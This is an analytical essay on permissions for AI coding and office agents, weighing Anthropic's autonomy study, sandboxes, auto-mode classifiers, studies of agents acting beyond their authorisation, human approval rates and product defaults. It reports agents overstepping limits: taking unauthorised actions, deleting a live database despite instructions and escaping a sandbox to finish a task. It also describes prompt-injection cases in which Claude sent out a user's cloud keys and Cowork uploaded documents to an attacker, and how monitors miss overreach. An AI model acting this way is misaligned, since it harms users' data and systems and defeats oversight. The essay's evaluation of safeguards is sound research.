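Anthropic's autonomy study, published on 18 February 2026, is the main evidence that people give agents more freedom as they get used to them. It covers Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when the default still required users to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of them with full auto-approval. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

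Anthropic interprets this as earned trust. New users check each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The company concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning models could handle more autonomy than people give them. But the product was improving over those months, and Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

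Fatigue could also explain this pattern. A user with 750 sessions has seen far more prompts than a user with ten, so if prompts wear people down, auto-approval should rise with experience. Anthropic reported in a May article that approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch.

The rise in interruptions doesn't rule this out. A user who turns off approval prompts can no longer refuse an action when asked, so she has to interrupt instead, and the same number of corrections would produce more interruptions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* also interprets the increase as small. Most interruptions seem to have had little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). "Excessive" may include some overreach, but none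 of the five most common reasons mentions a dangerous action.

It's also possible that few users changed their habits. Those who reach 750 sessions are the ones who kept using the agent. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and 80 never do. If all 20 keep using the agent but only 30 of the 80 do, auto-approvers make up 20 of the remaining 50, or 40%. Their share has doubled although nobody's habits changed. The study's chart covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before publication averaged about five a day. These are unusually heavy users, and someone whose agent had wiped her files might have quit before reaching that point. Tracking the same people over time would show how much of the rise comes from people changing their habits.

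Another result from the study supports broad access more directly. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of 998,481 actions by agents using its models were irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). If users can undo nearly everything, approving each step is a poor use of their time. A platform that asked only about irreversible actions would prompt users about once every 125 actions. But the sample still contained about 8,000 irreversible actions, and Claude made the estimate by looking at each action in isolation and couldn't always tell a real one from a test.

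### How a sandbox works

A sandbox limits what an action can affect, so nobody has to approve the action first. Someone lists in advance which folders the agent may change and which network addresses it may contact. The agent's software then runs each command inside a restricted process. When the command tries to open a file or a connection, the operating system checks the attempt against the list and blocks anything outside it. It does this regardless of what led the model to issue the command, including manipulation by an attacker.

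When Anthropic launched Claude Code, the agent could read files freely but needed the user's approval to change a file, run a shell command or use the network. Anthropic later added a sandbox where commands could read files but could write only inside the project folder and had no network access by default. The company reports that this cut permission prompts by 84%. In the sandbox, a malicious "cargo build" command could still read the user's private login key, but it couldn't send the key anywhere or change system settings.

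Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has stricter limits because the company didn't expect Cowork's users to be able to judge shell commands. The agent's code runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, which can access only the folders the user selects. The user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine. Users can also let the agent edit the files in a folder but not delete them.

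A sandbox can help even when the user has approved the dangerous instruction. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee an ordinary-looking request to run a prompt. The prompt's set-up steps included an instruction to read the employee's cloud keys and send them to an outside address. Claude followed it in 24 of 25 attempts. A reviewer checking the action against the user's wishes would have found nothing wrong, since the instruction came from the user. Blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the keys out of Claude's reach would have prevented the leak.

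But a sandbox can't stop an agent from causing harm through a channel it is allowed to use. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to function. An outside report showed that a malicious file could make Cowork upload the user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account, because the sandbox checked only the destination. Anthropic now rejects requests that don't carry the session's own token. It says that approving an address grants access to every function available there, which is much the same problem as an overly broad OAuth scope.

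A sandbox can also cover only some of an agent's tools. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands but not its file tools or MCP servers, so it isn't sufficient for fully unattended work. The software developer Willison (2026) complains that sandbox makers rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them.

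### How automated review works

Automated review keeps the check on each action but gives the job to a second model. In Claude Code this is called auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it handles a proposed action:

1. Fixed rules apply first. As Anthropic's configuration guide explains, the software blocks anything the user or her employer has banned, and prompts for anything they have marked "ask". It allows tools that can't change anything, such as file search. It also keeps narrow "always allow" rules, but drops broad ones such as permission to run any shell command.
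2. Edits inside the project folder go through without review, because the user can inspect them later in the project's version history.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block the action. It reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving. A fast pass gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a slower pass reasons through the case before deciding.
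4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project, and the agent tries to delete the branches on the shared server. The classifier should block this because the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine, and the deletion can't be undone.

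In Anthropic's tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 taken by its employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, auto mode's classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to.

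Those tests used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic later reported that auto mode caught 89% of dangerous commands in an experiment where people caught far fewer. It still advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes systems with auto mode.

A sandbox and a classifier work best together, since the sandbox limits the damage from an action the classifier wrongly allows. Neither limits what a thief can do with a stolen token, as in the Vercel breach.

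### The productivity claims

In *Running auto mode in production*, an article on the website for Anthropic's Claude products, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Auto mode removes most of the prompts that used to interrupt Claude Code, so this figure mostly describes what the setting does and doesn't show that people finish more work.

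The article also describes three customers. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and produced three sets of proposed code changes. At Gusto, a business software company, work that spans several projects no longer stalls while the agent waits for access to another folder. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 employees, and a manager there says the company's standard process for building software is "really only possible because of auto mode".

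These accounts may all be accurate, but Anthropic chose which customers to feature and published the article on the day it announced auto mode as the new default. Customers who saw no benefit, or whose agents caused damage, were unlikely to appear. None of the three accounts compares output before and after the change. Nuro's overnight agents also had an unusual advantage because their tasks had a numerical score that showed whether each attempt was an improvement.

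The featured users also limit what their agents do unsupervised. Nuro's engineer reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. A Gusto engineer checks every action by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. Garner's manager has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Gusto also gives its agents tightly scoped permissions before auto mode reviews anything, so at least one of Anthropic's success stories combines few prompts with narrow access.

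### Agents that exceed their authority

The main objection to broad access is that agents don't reliably stay within what the user asked for. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Each task specified the user's instruction, what would count as finishing, and which actions the user had not authorised. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum, but doesn't authorise it to post there.

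The researchers deliberately left the unauthorised actions technically possible, but made sure that the agent could finish without them. The test therefore shows what agents do when they have more access than they need. Four models attempted every task, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, effort and program.

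In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs when they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% when they didn't. But the user was a simulation that refused every unauthorised proposal, and a tired person might have approved some of them.

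Zhang and colleagues' figure of 19.2% is better read as how often agents overstep in situations that encourage it, because they built the tasks from cases where agents had already misbehaved. Nobody knows how common those situations are in ordinary work, so the researchers go too far when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what she authorised. Over a third of the unauthorised behaviour (36.6%) also came from tasks where it caused no direct safety or privacy harm. However, the test counted only the unauthorised actions that the researchers had listed beforehand, so it may have missed others.

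Reports from users show that such problems happen outside the laboratory. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) analysed 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026. It found 4,367 posts describing 6,623 failures, which it sorted into 23 categories. Of these failures, 15.7% concerned the limits of the agent's authority. The agent acted outside the task in 7.5% of all failures, took a consequential step without asking in 4.2%, and asked unnecessarily in only 1.2%.

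These shares don't measure how often agents fail, since people post about what annoys or alarms them. Complaints about needless questions may also be rare because users can turn many prompts off. In a follow-up study, Mittal and colleagues had 73 experienced users rate how serious examples of the failures were, with 14 to 17 people rating each category. The users rated needless questions among the least serious failures and bypassing a security control among the most serious.

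Across the 23 categories, participants expected the more serious failures to be harder to notice. This weakens the reading of Anthropic's study as evidence of earned trust. An experienced user who watches the agent and interrupts when needed will probably notice it repeating steps without making progress, but may not notice it disabling a security check.

### Better models and better limits

Defenders of broad access can reply that these failures will become rarer as models improve. The evidence for this is mixed. On Reddit, failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% of reported failures over the 18 months, though a share can also fall because other complaints became more common. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the choice of model mattered, but models that finished more tasks didn't take fewer unauthorised actions. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, completed about 95% of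 its tasks and still had the highest rate of unauthorised actions. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.1% at high effort and 19.3% at low). Anthropic writes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions, and that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task.

Clearer limits look more promising. When Pochampally gave three models a written rule that settled whether to act or ask, they chose correctly 97.3% to 100% of the time. Without such rules, all ten models asked the user less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for example, asked 47.5% of the time when judging and 4.2% when acting. Spelling out what the agent may do should prevent some overreach. But these were short tests, and the PocketOS agent deleted a live database despite an instruction not to run destructive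 commands. In 13% of the failures reported on Reddit, the agent also ignored an explicit instruction.

Limits that software enforces don't depend on the model following instructions, but they have to allow the actions the user wants and block the ones she doesn't. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a woman who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes suggestions but also archives and deletes some of the messages itself. A sandbox that lets the agent reach her mailbox wouldn't prevent this, but a read-only token would, and the agent could still do everything she asked.

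Access to a whole coding project is easier to defend than access to live mailboxes, payments and production systems, where mistakes reach other people and may be permanent. The agent may need to edit any file in the project, a sandbox can keep it away from everything else, and the developer can reverse its changes. Anthropic's featured customers already make roughly this distinction. To find out whether they are right, researchers would have to give agents the same work under broad and narrow access, and measure the tasks finished and the harm done.

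## Whether asking the user adds protection

A permission prompt prevents harm only when the user refuses a harmful action. In 2026, several researchers measured how often users do this by planting bad actions among ordinary ones and counting the refusals. People stopped about 14% of the bad actions in Anthropic's experiment and about 60% in one by an independent researcher.

### One dangerous command per session

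Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved the prompt.

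The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode, the automated review in Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands stopped only slightly, from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence so far of habituation to agent prompts, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor planted the command at a random point. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Habituation during the session can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Some may not have understood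 what they were reading, and others may have arrived with a habit of approving.

The testers also had little reason to care, since the code wasn't theirs and a bad command could not have lost them any data. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of deception through agents, argues that delegating a task shifts people from asking "Is this safe?" to asking "Is this done?" A developer protecting her own database might read more carefully.

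Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result a week before it began making auto mode the default. The announcement doesn't list the planted commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. Still, the gap between 14% and 89% is wide enough that moderate flaws in the test's design probably wouldn't reverse it for people in the testers' position.

### Flagged sessions from real use

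Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in sessions from May and June 2026 in which people were working on their own projects. Its safety pipeline had flagged these sessions for review, and all came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database.

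These percentages depend on which sessions the pipeline flagged. Suppose each mode had a million sessions, 63 of which involved serious harm. If the pipeline flagged those 63 and 937 harmless sessions under manual approval, the rate would be 6.3%. If it flagged all 63 harmful sessions in auto mode but 2,562 harmless ones, the rate would be 2.4%, although both modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic didn't publish the number of sessions or how often the pipeline flagged harmful and harmless ones.

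Users had also chosen their own mode, and people who work on live databases may have preferred manual approval. But auto mode sessions may last longer and give the agent more chances to do damage, which would bias the comparison in the opposite direction.

Even in manual mode, some actions can run without a person seeing them first. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt, and many of these rules covered practically any command. Some of the harm in "manual" sessions may therefore have come from actions the user was never asked to approve. The comparison is better evidence about manual mode as people set it up than about their judgement when the agent asks.

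### A simulated day with an assistant

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested people who don't write software. The study had no funding from a company or institution. In August 2026, 113 US adults supervised an imaginary assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. Each prompt described the action in plain language.

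The study compared three ways of giving permission. One group allowed or denied each action. For the second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the user. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Design | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Total time on permissions |
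|---|---|---|---|---|
| User decides every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Model reviews, then asks | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| User's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The 53.9% in the second row measures the users' judgement, because the model had flagged all seven overreach actions. Yan had fixed the model's decisions in advance, and it could only allow an action or ask the user. Blocking everything it flagged would have stopped all seven, along with three necessary actions, including the ride to the airport. Asking kept those three possible, but participants approved 46.1% of the overreach.

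This result is also weak evidence against the idea that people will pay more attention if they see fewer, more relevant prompts. Seven of the ten prompts in this group concerned overreach, compared with seven of 18 in the group that decided everything, yet this group refused overreach no more often. But a session of about 11 minutes is too short to show whether fewer prompts would keep people alert over several months.

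The group with standing rules did worst, mainly because most of its rules left the decision to the user. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreach actions this group faced, the rules blocked 31, allowed 15 and sent 199 back to the participants, who approved 133 of them.

Of the 35 participants, 23 chose "ask" for private information and ten chose "never". A "never" rule would have worked better, because none of the necessary actions involved private information and the rule would have blocked only overreach. Participants couldn't know this when they wrote the rule, and keeping the choice open was reasonable if they expected to judge each case well. But 17 of the 23 who chose "ask" then let the assistant read their private messages.

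It isn't clear why people with rules approved more than people without them, and Yan didn't ask participants for their reasons. Those with rules saw prompts only for categories they had marked "ask", so the two groups weren't answering quite the same prompts. That can't explain the overall difference, though, because the 39.6% also includes actions their rules blocked or allowed automatically. Writing the rules may have reassured people that they had already dealt with the risks.

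The wording may have mattered too. Before the simulated day, participants answered questions such as whether the assistant should look through financial accounts "which you didn't ask it to open". The later prompt mentioned only reading recent bank transactions. Participants approved 24 of the 56 prompts for overreaching actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Reminding them that they hadn't asked for the action might have reduced these approvals.

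Yan assigned the first participants at random but later recruited more people only for the group with rules, which weakens the comparison. In the original random sample, which had only 16 people in the rules group, rules still blocked 25.0 percentage points less overreach than deciding every action (95% interval 9.8 to 40.2). The extra recruitment therefore doesn't seem to have produced the result. The 5.7-point gap between the other two groups is much less certain because each had so few people.

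People in all three groups reported feeling about equally in control. This fits a preliminary 12-person study in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which found that people may not notice when they are supervising an agent less closely, though they can describe such times afterward. A user's confidence is therefore a poor guide to how much her approvals protect her.

### Why people caught 60% in one study and 14% in another

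An experiment by Hossain and colleagues, who tested approval screens of increasing detail, helps explain the difference.

| Study | People | What the prompt showed | Bad actions | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paid testers | A command | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, user decides every action | Adults outside software | A plain description | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | Unpaid volunteers | A short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
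| Hossain and colleagues, fullest screen | Unpaid volunteers | The consequence, with evidence and the user's own restriction | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

What the prompt shows affects whether users refuse unsafe requests. When Hossain and colleagues changed only the screen and kept the scenarios the same, refusals of unsafe requests rose by 31 percentage points, and participants' score on questions about what was happening rose from 57.1% to 81.7%. A shell command may mean nothing even to someone who reads all of it, but anyone can understand "Read your private messages". The fullest screen did no better than a plain log, though, when a violation depended on several linked steps. People approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each.

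Session length explains much less of the gap. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, which is far closer to their overall 13.6% than to Yan's 59.6%.

Participants in the other two studies were also more likely to be watching for problems. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant", and had just asked them about similar actions. More than a third of the actions they saw were overreach. Anthropic's testers were busy coding, and one bad command appeared among dozens of ordinary ones. People tend to miss rare problems while concentrating on something else, and real work is much more like Anthropic's study in this respect.

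People can protect themselves when they treat supervising an agent as their main task. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watched agents use websites with manipulative designs. Supervision helped, mostly because people stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. But supervising was tiring, and people who focused on the agent noticed less of the manipulation on the page.

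Expertise doesn't seem to explain the gap, since the people with no software background did better. Anthropic's article calls its participants "professional testers", but the caption on its chart, which Willison reproduces, calls them "paid developers". The company doesn't say how well they understood shell commands. In the survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, most were very worried about leaked secrets and unsafe commands, but knowing about past incidents was not associated with more careful approval. For six of seven types of action, developers in safety-critical work reported approving without close review more often than others did.

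The studies also defined bad actions differently. In Yan's study, overreach included calling the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would consider helpful. Of the 34 people who decided every action, 30 allowed the call. Excluding it raises the share of overreach this group blocked from 59.6% to 67.6%. A person can also refuse a lounge pass because she doesn't want one, without noticing any risk, and someone who agrees to $12 of travel insurance may want it. In Anthropic's study, by contrast, people had to recognise a danger to refuse the commands.

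Yan's participants refused 59.6% of overreaching actions and only about 6% of necessary ones, so they weren't refusing at random. But in the earlier worked example, the benefits of prompts began to outweigh their drawbacks at a catch rate of about 59%. Yan's participants were barely above that rate, and Anthropic's testers were far below it.

### Reusing the user's earlier answers

If asking about every action wears people out and broad rules rarely settle anything, a platform could let each answer cover a few more actions. *Options, Not Clicks* tests one version, ConLeash, which limits "always allow" to a stated boundary. For example, when an agent wants to search files for prices, the user can permanently allow searches in the sales folder. The agent can then search that folder without asking, but it needs new permission to search the whole home directory. An ordinary "always allow" for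 the search tool would cover both searches.

Sixteen people tried ConLeash and an ordinary permission prompt on replayed tasks. In one task, the agent emailed a project update to the engineering team the user had named, then sent confidential revenue figures to addresses at a contractor and a vendor. Participants chose "always allow" for 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompt. ConLeash could then approve 41.9% of the agent's actions without asking. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash.

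These results suggest that people will use narrower permissions if the prompt offers them, but they don't show that those permissions prevented harm. The study reports which options people chose but not how often they refused when the agent crossed a boundary. In Yan's experiment, people approved most of the overreaching actions they were asked about. One of ConLeash's designers also ran each ConLeash session by video call, which may have encouraged participants to say they liked the system.

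A separate test replayed 50 work sessions from six developers to measure how often ConLeash would have had to ask the user. Of the 1,435 actions in those sessions, 291 crossed a boundary. ConLeash detected 278 of these crossings, or between five and six per session, while Claude Code's auto mode stopped six, or 2%. Most of the crossings weren't necessarily dangerous, and auto mode looks for risky actions without tracking what the user has previously allowed, so the 2% isn't a fair measure of how well it stops harmful actions.

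Firm prohibitions may be more protective because they leave the user nothing to decide later. Participants also wrote instructions such as "never send the w2 file to others", and ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48. The three failures involved vague instructions such as "don't touch my photos". But the researchers had told participants what to protect in each task, and people at work might not think beforehand about what needs protecting.

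Software could go further and predict the user's answer. In their study of an imaginary assistant, Wu and colleagues gave a language model each person's earlier decisions about sharing data, some personal details and predictions based on people with similar preferences. The model's predictions matched the person's answers 85.1% of the time. In the quarter of cases where it was most confident, it was right 94.4% of the time.

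The 85.1% accuracy is less impressive than it looks. About 69% of the answers in the data allowed sharing, so software that always allowed sharing would have been right about that often. The researchers also excluded every answer in which a person wanted the assistant to ask again next time, which probably removed many of the hard cases. Across all remaining cases, the model allowed 15.2% of the sharing that people had refused.

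As with the phone software, predicting users' approvals helps only if those approvals were sound. Wu and colleagues encouraged their participants to think about privacy, but approvals clicked at work may reflect fatigue. Software that perfectly predicted the decisions of Anthropic's testers would have approved 86% of the dangerous commands.

### What automated review misses

Most published miss rates for automated review come from the companies that sell it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version for its coding agent, Codex. This reviewer checks only actions that would leave the sandbox and approves about 99% of them. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's auto mode with synthetic attacks.

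| Reviewer | Test | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 11% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | Apollo's synthetic attacks | 7%, down from 12% before changes |
| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic cases of overreach | 9.7% |
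| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% |

The highest miss rate comes from the only test that used real cases, though it is also the smallest, with 52 actions. Some of those actions were included because an Anthropic employee had refused them, so people do sometimes catch overreach. Anthropic writes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

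A reviewer's miss rate also depends on how many interruptions the company will accept. Auto mode's quick first pass missed 6.6% of real overreach but flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. The slower second pass cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. Anthropic could therefore catch more overreach by blocking more harmless actions.

Prompt injection tests can make a reviewer look more effective than it is when the agent already resists the attacks. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 720 attack attempts, and none succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks on average succeeded against the same models with no permission checks, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Against OpenAI's model, 19.03% succeeded without review and 5.83% with it, which is better evidence that review helps. Trębacz and colleagues warn that attackers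 can still mislead OpenAI's reviewer and that it doesn't guarantee security.

Willison agrees that automated review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wants more independent evidence about prompt injection. He gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some files before running the tests. The download command looks routine, but the program it fetches steals the user's data. As with "cargo build", neither a person nor a model can detect the harm from the command alone.

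*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that existing automated reviewers let much more harm through than a system that first ran each command in a disposable copy of the workspace and checked what changed. When the user's request was ambiguous, outside tests such as *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026) also found more misses than Anthropic reported.

Automated review has a clear advantage over the kind of approval Anthropic's testers gave, but no published experiment compares it with approval by an attentive expert who has a clear prompt and something to lose.

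### An experiment that would settle the question

A better experiment would randomly assign people who already use a coding agent to one of four kinds of review while they work on their own projects. One group would approve commands as they do now, and a second would see plain descriptions of the commands' consequences. Automated review would block risky actions in the third group and prompt users about them in the fourth. Everyone would keep the same sandbox and access, so that only the review differed.

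Participants would agree beforehand to occasional tests. Over several months, the software would plant dangerous requests at random points and intercept them, so that approving one did no damage. Random timing would let researchers separate the effect of seeing more prompts on people's care from differences between fast and slow workers. Researchers would also record how often people refused harmless actions, how much work they finished and how long they spent on permissions.

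About 200 people per group, each shown one planted request, would usually be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 14% from one of 25%. But people may answer differently once they know that some requests are tests, so researchers would also need to count real harm, which takes far more data. If serious harm occurred in 1 in 10,000 sessions under one kind of review and half as often under another (made-up rates), detecting the difference would take roughly 470,000 sessions per group. Only a large platform could run that study, and it would need to let outside researchers set the measures in advance and analyse the results.

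## Whether users keep the defaults they are given

Prompts, automated review and sandboxes protect only the people who leave them on, and a user can often turn them off in a few seconds. Research on pensions and other everyday choices finds that people tend to keep a default even when it is easy to change. Many users of coding agents, however, have switched from a strict default to a much looser setting.

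### Why defaults stick

In *Partitioning Default Effects* (2011), Dinner, Johnson and colleagues discuss three reasons why people keep a default. Changing it takes effort, so people put it off. They may also take the default as advice from whoever set it. And they tend to treat it as a reference point, so anything they would give up by switching feels like a loss, and losses usually weigh more than equal gains. A user whose agent starts by asking about everything might therefore see auto-approval mainly as a loss of control, while someone who starts with auto-approval might see permission prompts mainly as a loss of speed.

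The best-known evidence comes from a US company's pension plan. Until 1998, employees had to sign up to join. The company then began to enrol new staff automatically, with 3% of their pay going into a low-risk fund unless they chose otherwise. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) found that 86% of employees hired in the year after the change were in the plan, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before, even though the earlier group had had more time to join.

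About three quarters of the new participants stayed at the 3% rate, which few earlier employees had chosen. Some would probably have saved more if they had been required to pick a rate. The default also influenced employees who enrolled themselves. Among those hired before the change, the ones who joined the plan after it put more money into the default fund than the ones who joined before it. They may have taken the company's choice as advice, since inertia can't explain the difference.

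*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. An effect of that size would raise the share of people choosing an option from half to roughly three quarters when it is made the default. Results varied a lot, with several studies finding no significant effect and two finding that the default made people less likely to choose the option. Defaults had more influence when people saw them as advice or as the status quo.

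Defaults also fail when people already know what they want. In *When a Nudge Isn't Enough* (2013), Bronchetti, Dee and colleagues tried directing part of low-income Americans' tax refunds into savings bonds by default. The default had no effect on saving, apparently because people had already planned how to spend the money.

A default can also be too demanding. In *Testing the Effect of Defaults on the Thermostat Settings of OECD Employees*, Brown, Johnstone and colleagues (2013) lowered the default temperature on office thermostats. A one-degree cut reduced the temperatures people chose more than a two-degree cut did, presumably because people put up with a slightly cool office but turned up the heating when it got cold.

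### What agents do by default

In their mid-2026 walkthrough of five commercial agents, Michael and Roesner set up new accounts, connected a test Gmail account or a local folder, and asked each agent to do something its settings should have allowed, such as drafting and sending an email. They repeated the task under each available setting, then revoked the access and checked whether the agent still had it. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings to test.

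Several of these products have changed since Michael and Roesner tested them, so the table uses later documentation where possible. For Anthropic's apps, it uses *Get started with Claude Cowork* and *Use Claude Cowork safely*. For OpenAI's products, it uses *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* and, for Codex, *Agent approvals & security*. The table also includes Claude Code, which they didn't test. The rows for Claude and Cowork show Auto mode, which Anthropic is rolling out as the default on every paid plan except Enterprise.

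| Product | Date and source | Runs without asking | Asks first | How long access lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude with connected accounts | November 2026, Anthropic | Most actions, unless an automated check flags them | Any tool the user has set to "Always ask" | Until the user disconnects the account |
| Claude Cowork with local folders | Autumn 2026, Anthropic; June 2026 for duration, Michael and Roesner | Most work in connected folders, after an automated check | Permanently deleting a file | Old sessions kept their access, and the app offered no way to revoke it |
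| ChatGPT with connected apps | August 2026, OpenAI | Low-risk actions | Some higher-risk actions; it may refuse others | Until the user disconnects the account |
| ChatGPT agent mode | June 2026, Michael and Roesner | Actions in its remote browser, such as opening Gmail | No permission prompts | No permission to revoke |
| Codex | June 2026, OpenAI | Reading, editing and running commands in the project folder, without network access | Using the network or editing files elsewhere | The user can change modes at any time; saved rules last until she edits them |
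| Claude Code | November 2026, Anthropic | Most actions, after automated review | Actions covered by an "ask" rule | The user can change modes at any time; saved rules last until she edits them |

ChatGPT's default has become looser. In the walkthrough, its chat mode asked before every action covered by a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to turn this off. By late August, ChatGPT approved low-risk actions automatically unless another policy overrode the default. OpenAI says actions such as sending an email or deleting a file may need more review. For some personal accounts, approval prompts can also offer "Always allow".

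Claude's default has also become looser, but users have gained a stricter option. Michael and Roesner found that Claude could create email drafts unasked even under "Needs approval", and that users could stop this only by blocking the tool. Anthropic now states that a tool with this setting can run without asking in Auto mode. A user who wants a prompt every time can switch to Manual mode or set the tool to "Always ask", which Anthropic is gradually introducing.

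A user who chose "Needs approval" to check each email herself may therefore get an automated check instead once Auto becomes her default, even though she hasn't changed the setting. "Always ask" has a drawback too, because her answer replaces the automated check for that tool. If she approves a dangerous request by reflex, that check won't catch it.

Cowork's tasks now run on Anthropic's servers and can reach a local folder only while the desktop app is open, so closing the app temporarily cuts off access. Neither of Anthropic's Cowork guides explains how to permanently revoke access to a folder, which was the problem Michael and Roesner found.

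Turning prompts back on doesn't disconnect an account either. OpenAI warns that changing an app's permission in ChatGPT doesn't revoke access the account provider has already granted. A user who chooses "Always ask" might believe she has narrowed the agent's access, but the agent's token still works as before. Access to websites can be easier to review. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a settings page that lists every site where the user has clicked "always allow" and lets her revoke each permission.

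Some defaults depend on how easily the user could undo a mistake. Codex recommends letting the agent edit a folder if it has version control, which keeps earlier copies of files, and recommends read-only access otherwise. By default, Anthropic's platform for developers building their own agents runs built-in tools without asking but requires approval for tools from MCP servers. If a server's owner adds new tools later, they can't run until the developer approves them.

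### How many users leave a strict default

Claude Code's old default was to require approval before every file change and shell command, which Anthropic called "purposefully conservative". By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point loosened this default, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

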